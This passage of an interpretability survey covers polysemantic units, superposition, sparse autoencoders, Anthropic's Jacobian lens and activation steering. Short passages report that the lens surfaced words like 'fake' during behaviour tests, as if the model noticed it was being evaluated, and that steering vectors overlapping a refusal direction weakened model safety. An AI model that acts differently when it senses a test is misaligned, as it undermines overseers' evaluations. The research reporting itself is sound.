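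The number of alternatives also varies between questions within a model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that need an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before answering "Scar". For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, in this case "Simba". He tested all 4,096 subsets of these units in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

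All 12 selected units together made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets that shared no units each had this effect on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, and the study is small, so the link with confidence needs a separate test. The search also covered only the 12 selected units and could have missed subsets that include other units.

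Some narrower questions do have a single answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. The task was to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, that carried the answer. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two. In each of those five, exactly one pair among the 144 heads was enough.

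He and colleagues also calculate how many interventions a claim about a mechanism requires. If α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D the average information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, the expected number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D.

With a 5% risk and D = 0.01, about 300 trials are needed. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough, just as checking the extremes repeatedly never distinguishes x from x¹⁰.

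They used this approach on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and established 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the range of trials they had registered in advance. A typical claim is that some set of at most two heads carries the answer. This can be true even if several such sets exist, so researchers can confirm it without first finding a unique explanation. The claim does not describe how those heads compute the answer.

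## Why single units mix several ideas, and attempts to separate them

Unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, which is a problem for every method so far that studies units one at a time. Pictures of what activates the unit can be accurate, and people can predict its responses, but the unit may still not correspond to a single concept in the network. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether single units are the right parts to describe.

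### Units against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single units have distinct meanings in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. To find out what unit i responds to, a researcher looks up the test images x with the highest value of φ(x)·e_i, where φ(x) is the layer's list of activations and e_i has a 1 for unit i and 0 for every other unit. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v. The handwritten digits that most activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also picked out photographs that looked alike. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in single units.

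They judged the likeness by eye, and their test is easy to pass. Some of their rows consist almost entirely of one digit, and several images of the digit 2 will share strokes no matter how they were chosen.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They gathered images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, or the whole scene, for 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they

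1. found the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions;
2. enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the pixels above that level;
3. compared the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both).

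A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. Two regions of 1,000 pixels pass with only 77 pixels in common, but scores are limited because a unit marks just 0.5% of positions. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even a perfect detector could score no more than 0.1. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Crowd workers accepted the automatic label for 71% of the interpretable units in AlexNet's fifth layer, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

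Bau and colleagues then tested whether units are more meaningful than random directions. They took the 256 channels of the fifth layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix Q. The next layer can undo this by applying the transpose of Q, so the network still computes the same function. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, though it should have matched about as many if random directions were as meaningful as units.

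Because the count covers distinct concepts, it would also fall if many of the new directions matched the same few concepts. It also misses any concept that people had not labelled. The count is still better evidence than rows of similar images. The two results are compatible, because the images that activate a direction most can look alike even if the direction doesn't mark the right pixels. Olah and colleagues' experience in *Feature Visualization*, described earlier, was broadly consistent with both results.

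*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual units might be meaningful in only some layers. The function max(0, z) acts on each unit separately, so a rotation before that step would change what the layer computes. This is a reason to expect training to line features up with units. A language model also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating that list and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it would leave the outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. Unit 55 is in a layer where there is reason to expect features to line up with units, so something else must explain why it mixes several ideas.

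### Superposition in a toy network

Elhage and colleagues explain mixed units by superposition. They assume that a network represents each feature by a direction, and that a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network that tolerates some overlap can represent many more features.

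To see whether training produces such an arrangement, they built networks for which they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimise Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. With 20 features and five dimensions, a model without the max function always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A model with the max function did the same when every feature was usually present, but represented more than five when the features were sparse.

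For example, the best arrangement of three equally important features in two dimensions puts their directions 120 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product W_i·W_j is then 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for any two different features.

| Features present | Sums for features 1, 2, 3 | After max(0, z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
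| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because the max function removes the negative interference. When two features appear together, each is recovered as 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three appear, the output is the same as when none do. Sparsity makes the arrangement worthwhile because it makes these errors rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, only about 5% of the inputs with any features have two or more, compared with 57% if each is present half the time.

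The switch to superposition is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues studied it with two features and a single dimension, where the network can either drop one feature, with W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. For equally important features that are each present with probability p = 1 − S, a short calculation gives the average error of each choice. Dropping a feature and always guessing its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Dropping a feature is better when p is above 4/7, and storing both is better when p is below it. At p = 0.1, storing both gives about a ninth of the error. The best weights therefore jump from one arrangement to the other at p = 4/7. The trained networks showed the same kind of jump, which the researchers call a phase change.

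They also found that features which never occur together tend to take opposite directions, while features which occur together tend to stay at right angles. A unit might therefore combine cats and cars because they seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so the overlap rarely causes an error. Nobody has shown that this explains unit 55. The toy networks show that training can produce superposition, but the researchers supplied the features themselves, made most of them independent, and say that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

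### Other explanations for mixed units

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and two features. The features' directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes. Each unit then responds to both features, although there are no more features than units. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features perfectly.

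*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another explanation, based on how language models learn. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, each calls for a different next token, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit. The researchers also trained models that allowed only one active unit at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic units. They concluded that redesigning language models would not be enough to make each unit represent a single feature.

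A unit that appears to mix several ideas might also be responding to a single property that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues allow for this by defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are any more basic than single units. If a space holds more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Directions are then polysemantic too, and the network relies on non-linear functions to keep the features apart. In a network built from max(0, z), each set of active units defines a region with its own linear function. Moving further along a direction can cross into another region, where the direction has a different effect on the output. A label such as "the dog direction" may therefore hold only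 over a limited range of activations.

These explanations call for different remedies. If features are only misaligned with the units, a rotation can separate them, but superposition requires a list with more directions than units. Finding such a list is possible only if few features are active at a time, as Cunningham and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Mathematicians call this task sparse dictionary learning.

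### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. To apply a sparse one to a language model, researchers

1. run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer at each token;
2. compute the strength of each feature, f_i(x) = max(0, e_i·x + c_i), where e_i and c_i are trained weights;
3. rebuild the activations as x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i;
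4. adjust e, c, d and b to lower the loss;
5. collect the texts that activate each feature and look for a description that fits them.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the loss

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises active features, so that most of them stay at zero for any given token. The sum multiplies each f_i by the length of d_i because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing x̂, by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i.

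The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If x consists of one feature at strength 1 along a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn combinations of features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have directions of length 1 at right angles. When both are present at strength 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, but a single "red triangle" feature reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ. If red triangles are common and the dictionary has space, adding the combined feature lowers the loss, whether or not the model represents red triangles as a single feature.

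The encoder in step 2 is deliberately simple. Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful algorithm could recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An encoder that resembles one of the model's own layers is less likely to do that.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one MLP layer of 512 units, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

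The researchers admit they never found a satisfactory single measure of success. For a few features with a clear meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they calculated how much more likely the right kind of token was when the feature was active. One of them also rated a random sample of features and units against a rubric, and the features scored much higher than the units. As a further check, they looked at each feature's effect on the predicted next token, since training had used only the layer's activations.

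Templeton and colleagues moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and to the residual stream halfway through it. They trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

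On average, fewer than 300 of the autoencoder's features were active on each token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature mentioned in the first section came from this autoencoder. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

To check the descriptions of four features, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating texts for each. Texts that activated a feature strongly nearly always fitted its description. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments, so its name describes its strong activations better than its weak ones, as with many image channels. The researchers say they chose these four features because they were straightforward. They also caution against reading too much into features for lying or power-seeking, since a model needs some representation of lies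 to understand a story about them.

### Evidence that the features are not the model's own

An autoencoder returns a list of features whatever data it is given, so a good description of a feature does not by itself show that the model uses that feature. Several results since 2023 suggest that the list depends partly on the method used to produce it.

Much of the activation is missing from the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance, so features leave up to 35% unexplained. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* that this share depends strongly on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty. Their image network sorts pictures of human nerve cells into healthy ones and three groups with mutations linked to Parkinson's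 disease. The unexplained variance fell from 73% to 30% as the dictionary grew from 1,024 to 8,192 features with the penalty fixed. When they instead fixed the dictionary at 4,096 features and made the penalty 16 times stronger, it rose from 24% to 72%.

They used the strongest penalty for their interpretability analyses, so their clearest pictures come from an autoencoder that misses nearly three quarters of the variance. Accuracy in telling the four groups apart fell only slightly, from 90.3% with the original activations to 88.2%. Most of the lost variance therefore did not matter for that task, but it could matter for another.

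Larger dictionaries also change the features themselves. Bricken and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". No particular dictionary size appears to produce features that cannot be divided further.

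Even at a fixed size, an autoencoder's features vary with its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and found that different runs shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty described above varied less between runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. This is a more direct problem than the mismatch between separately trained image networks, because the model under study was the same in every run.

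In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, a control like the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still gives each token its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word. A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that the model learned the feature, although the finding doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless.

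Practical tests in 2025 were discouraging too. The usual alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe, a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples of the property they want to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where good autoencoder features ought to help. Those features sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, ordinary probes worked almost perfectly, while probes built on autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. The group announced that it would give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

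### Replies from defenders

Bricken and colleagues describe themselves as agnostic on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description. They did find similar features in different models, which they take as a hint that features are more than a by-product of one network. If features are a convenient description, two different dictionaries can both be useful. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but less reassuring for someone who wants to establish that a model contains no feature for deception, since another dictionary might have included one.

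A better answer to the result on random networks is that activating examples are only half of the evidence. The other half is how the output changes when somebody changes a feature, and a random network has no sensible output to change. The swap of "Texas" for "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave evidence of this second kind. But this answer applies only to features that somebody has tested this way, a tiny fraction of the millions in a dictionary.

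Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) responded to the comparisons with probes in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal a property that nobody thought of. The 2025 tests measured detection of known properties, so they remove the case for autoencoders where labels exist but do little to weaken the case for using them to discover unknown properties.

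### Reading words from activations in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders and the related transcoders behind attribution graphs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method that does not use a trained dictionary. It looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

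Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token. A small change to h alters the last layer's numbers at that token and at all later ones, and backpropagation gives the rates of change as a matrix, called a Jacobian. On a single prompt, these rates mix the model's general tendency to talk about something with whatever that prompt happens to require. The researchers therefore average the matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Their "Jacobian lens" is then

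lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the list of numbers and W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, so nobody has to guess a label from examples, and no second network has random starting weights.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else in the activations, the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, swaps made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

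The model appears to use "spider" before it has computed "8". To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. They found that swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth.

They relate the method to superposition. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the lens directions are the ones on that list tied to words. They define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by combining a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features line up with it. Most of the remaining features concern syntax and bookkeeping.

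To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they found directions for concepts without the lens, split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the two parts separately.

| Task | Share of variance inside | Success, inside part | Success, outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

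A swap succeeded in the first task if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the second if the new answer ranked first. When the researchers stopped the part outside the J-space from re-entering it in later layers, that part's success rate fell to zero in the first task and 6% in the second. The result in the first row is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The second row is more informative because the model never says the swapped concept.

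A word that appears in the lens can affect the model's output in one task and not in another. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was visible in the lens in both cases, so someone who read only the lens would have wrongly concluded that the continuation depended on it. In another experiment, the model broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although it could report the line's length when asked.

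When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an unspoken step. It barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a review was positive. This supports their comparison with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

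There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. Anthropic invited a commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the developers of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the lens can run on another model but not that the larger results hold there.

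Gurnee and colleagues also propose the lens for safety checks. In some tests of the model's behaviour it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had registered that the situation was staged. Such a word is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence, because the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swaps also worked poorly for small numbers. The experiments don't show whether the model calculates with them outside the J-space or represents them by directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

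## Experiments that change activations to change the output

The Jacobian lens only suggested that Claude used "spider" to count legs, so researchers tested this by swapping "spider" with "ant". Such interventions are stronger evidence than recordings, which can't show whether later layers use what a unit detects. If a researcher changes only the unit's activation, that must be the cause of any change in the output.

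Interventions have weaknesses of their own. Besides the problem of redundant units, they can force activations that the network never produces by itself.

### Whether the easily described units matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend most on the units that are easiest to describe. They scored each unit by its class selectivity,

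(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that only cats activate scores 1. They then set one unit at a time to zero (a whole channel in convolutional networks) and measured how much the error on test images rose.

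Deleting a network's more selective units did not reliably do more damage than deleting its less selective ones. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that methods that focus on highly selective units, such as activation maximisation, may therefore be misleading.

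Their measurements don't fully support that warning. The index measures selectivity only for whole classes, but many visualised channels respond to parts and textures. The 2015 face detector would probably score low because faces appear in photographs of many classes, even though one word describes what it detects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features.

They also averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found units that mattered a lot to particular classes but little to overall accuracy. Random directions were less specialised than the units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews the conflicting results and notes that deleting a class-selective unit can lower accuracy on a different class from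 the one it responds to, while accuracy on other classes improves enough to hide the loss in the average.

Deleting units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed them to learn. Morcos and Leavitt describe an experiment that penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that deleting selective units does more damage early in training than later.

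### Snow detectors and ski resorts

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off each of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others.

The four channels whose removal most harmed the network's recognition of "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose these channels only by that harm and labelled them separately, by comparing them with objects in the images, as in *Network Dissection*. The labels nevertheless fit a ski resort, which is evidence that they are right.

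| Channels switched off | Accuracy, "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy, all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

They ranked the channels on training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's own 20 most important channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

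Bau and colleagues also found that channels important to many classes match human concepts better than channels important to one class or none. This finding and the 2018 result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A snow detector helps to recognise several kinds of scene, so its class selectivity is low even though it matches the concept "snow" well.

The same channels partly explain how adversarial examples work. When a tiny change to an image of a ski resort made the network label it a bedroom, the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones important to the original class and the new one. In this network, at least, the attack works through channels that people can describe, although this doesn't explain how such small pixel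 changes alter them.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Deleting units from a classifier mostly shows what it can no longer do. In an image generator, researchers can also switch units on and see whether the expected object appears. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit helps draw a tree rather than detect one.

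For a set of channels U, they compared two versions of each picture, one with U forced to a high constant and one with U forced to zero. A separate program marked the pixels that showed the object. They defined

average causal effect = (share of object pixels with U on) − (share with U off),

averaged over many pictures and positions. An object usually depends on several channels, so they used gradients to search for a small set with a large effect.

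Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of 512 channels in a generator of conference rooms, choosing a different 20 for each type of object. This removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs usually only shrank. They suspect that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Their 2020 paper reports that switching off 20 tree channels in a generator of church scenes removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures. The generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

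Turning on 20 door channels added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building. Turning on the same channels in the sky or on a tree added nothing. Describing these channels as drawing doors is correct but incomplete, because later layers can cancel a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

The researchers also looked for channels that cause visible flaws in the pictures, and flagged 20 by eye in about ten minutes. Switching these off reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far a set of pictures is from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which channels were switched off. People preferred the repaired pictures in 72.4% of comparisons. The test used pictures that strongly activated the flagged channels, so the benefit for an average picture is probably smaller.

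### Adding a direction to a language model's activations

For language models, the usual intervention adds a steering vector v to the activations h of one layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv.

The strength α says how far to push, and v usually has length 1. A negative α pushes the other way.

One way to get v is to collect texts that show a property and texts that don't, record the activations for both, and subtract the averages:

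v = mean(h for texts with the property) − mean(h for texts without it).

The vector v also includes any other difference between the two sets. If the polite examples are longer than the rude ones, the "politeness" vector may partly represent length.

Another way is to use the direction d of a sparse-autoencoder feature, which requires no labelled texts but does require a correct description of the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common variant that holds the feature's activation f at a chosen value α. They keep the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so everything except the feature cancels out and the change reduces to

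h ← h + (α − f)d.

The push is therefore smaller when the feature is already active.

How well steering works can depend heavily on the layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark, tested difference-of-means vectors at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The vectors scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, on a scale from 0 to 2. With every method, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the user's instruction. At the earlier layers, increasing the strength first brought more of the concept into the text and then less, while at the later layers the concept mostly kept growing stronger.

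A failure to steer is weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept, because the result can depend on which tokens and which parts of the model the steering vectors come from. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed these two choices.

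### How one push moves other features

Superposition makes side effects likely, because directions that overlap can't move independently. Let v and u be directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3, where v stands for "formal" and u for "refuses the request". The reading along u is the dot product u·h. After steering with α = 10, it becomes

u·(h + 10v) = u·h + 10 × 0.3 = u·h + 3.

Later layers now receive a refusal signal that is 3 higher, which was not the intended effect. Using v′ = v − 0.3u instead of v removes the overlap, so the reading along u stays unchanged, but the reading along v rises by 9.1 instead of 10.

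Something similar happens in real models. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier work in which the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted how much the steering weakened a model's safety. Removing the refusal direction from the vector did not fully restore safety. The overlap between the two therefore accounts for only part of the effect, perhaps because a single direction doesn't capture everything that makes a model refuse.

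### Golden Gate Claude and persona vectors

In the best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

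These replies are good evidence that the feature's label is right, but the intervention gives only crude control over the output. A person who wants help with a budget gets a worse answer, and Anthropic described the model as a research demonstration that might behave unexpectedly.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers steered models' character traits with what they call persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their means. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The book suggests that subtraction could correct unwanted changes in character that fine-tuning introduced.

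Persona vectors are also meant for monitoring, since a rising value of v·h could be a sign that a trait is emerging. Using the same vector to monitor and to steer assumes that the direction that reveals a trait also controls it, but experiments with other concepts have shown that this is often false. Later researchers made ten persona vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a standard personality model, and showed that they can be combined arithmetically.

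### Why a vector works on some inputs and not others

A steering vector that works on average may still fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for some concepts, spurious biases strongly affected how well steering worked on each input. For example, if the desired answer were usually option "A" in the training examples, the vector might partly push the model towards the letter A. It would then seem to work where "A" is the desired answer and fail where it is "B". Vectors often worked on new prompts, but for several concepts, reasonable changes in wording made them fail.

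*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired texts pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector, which is their average. Suppose that two pairs of texts give differences of (3, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second difference, so the vector has no component along the change in that pair. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and its cosine with each of them is 0.95. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups.

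Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also found that separation strongly predicts how well steering works, after allowing for differences between layers and datasets. In a synthetic experiment with superposition, where they knew the true direction of each feature, vectors with better separation lay closer to that direction. Researchers can use separation as a quick check before they try a vector, but the relationship is a correlation with clear exceptions.

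### Steering vectors against prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to make a language model mention a concept, such as baseball, is to ask for it in the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, in two versions of Gemma-2 with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they had 144 training examples and ten test instructions. They chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

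Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent reply that ignores the question therefore earns nothing, however much it says about baseball.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

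| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen as best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

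Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead was larger on the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07. The comparison arguably favours prompting because developers train such models to follow instructions, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose a method for practical use.

The autoencoder's low score is harder to interpret, because it depends on both the features and their automatically written labels. A mislabelled feature will fail this test even if it controls something else perfectly. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

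### Replies and measurements of damage in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they found the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. They then kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B with those features.

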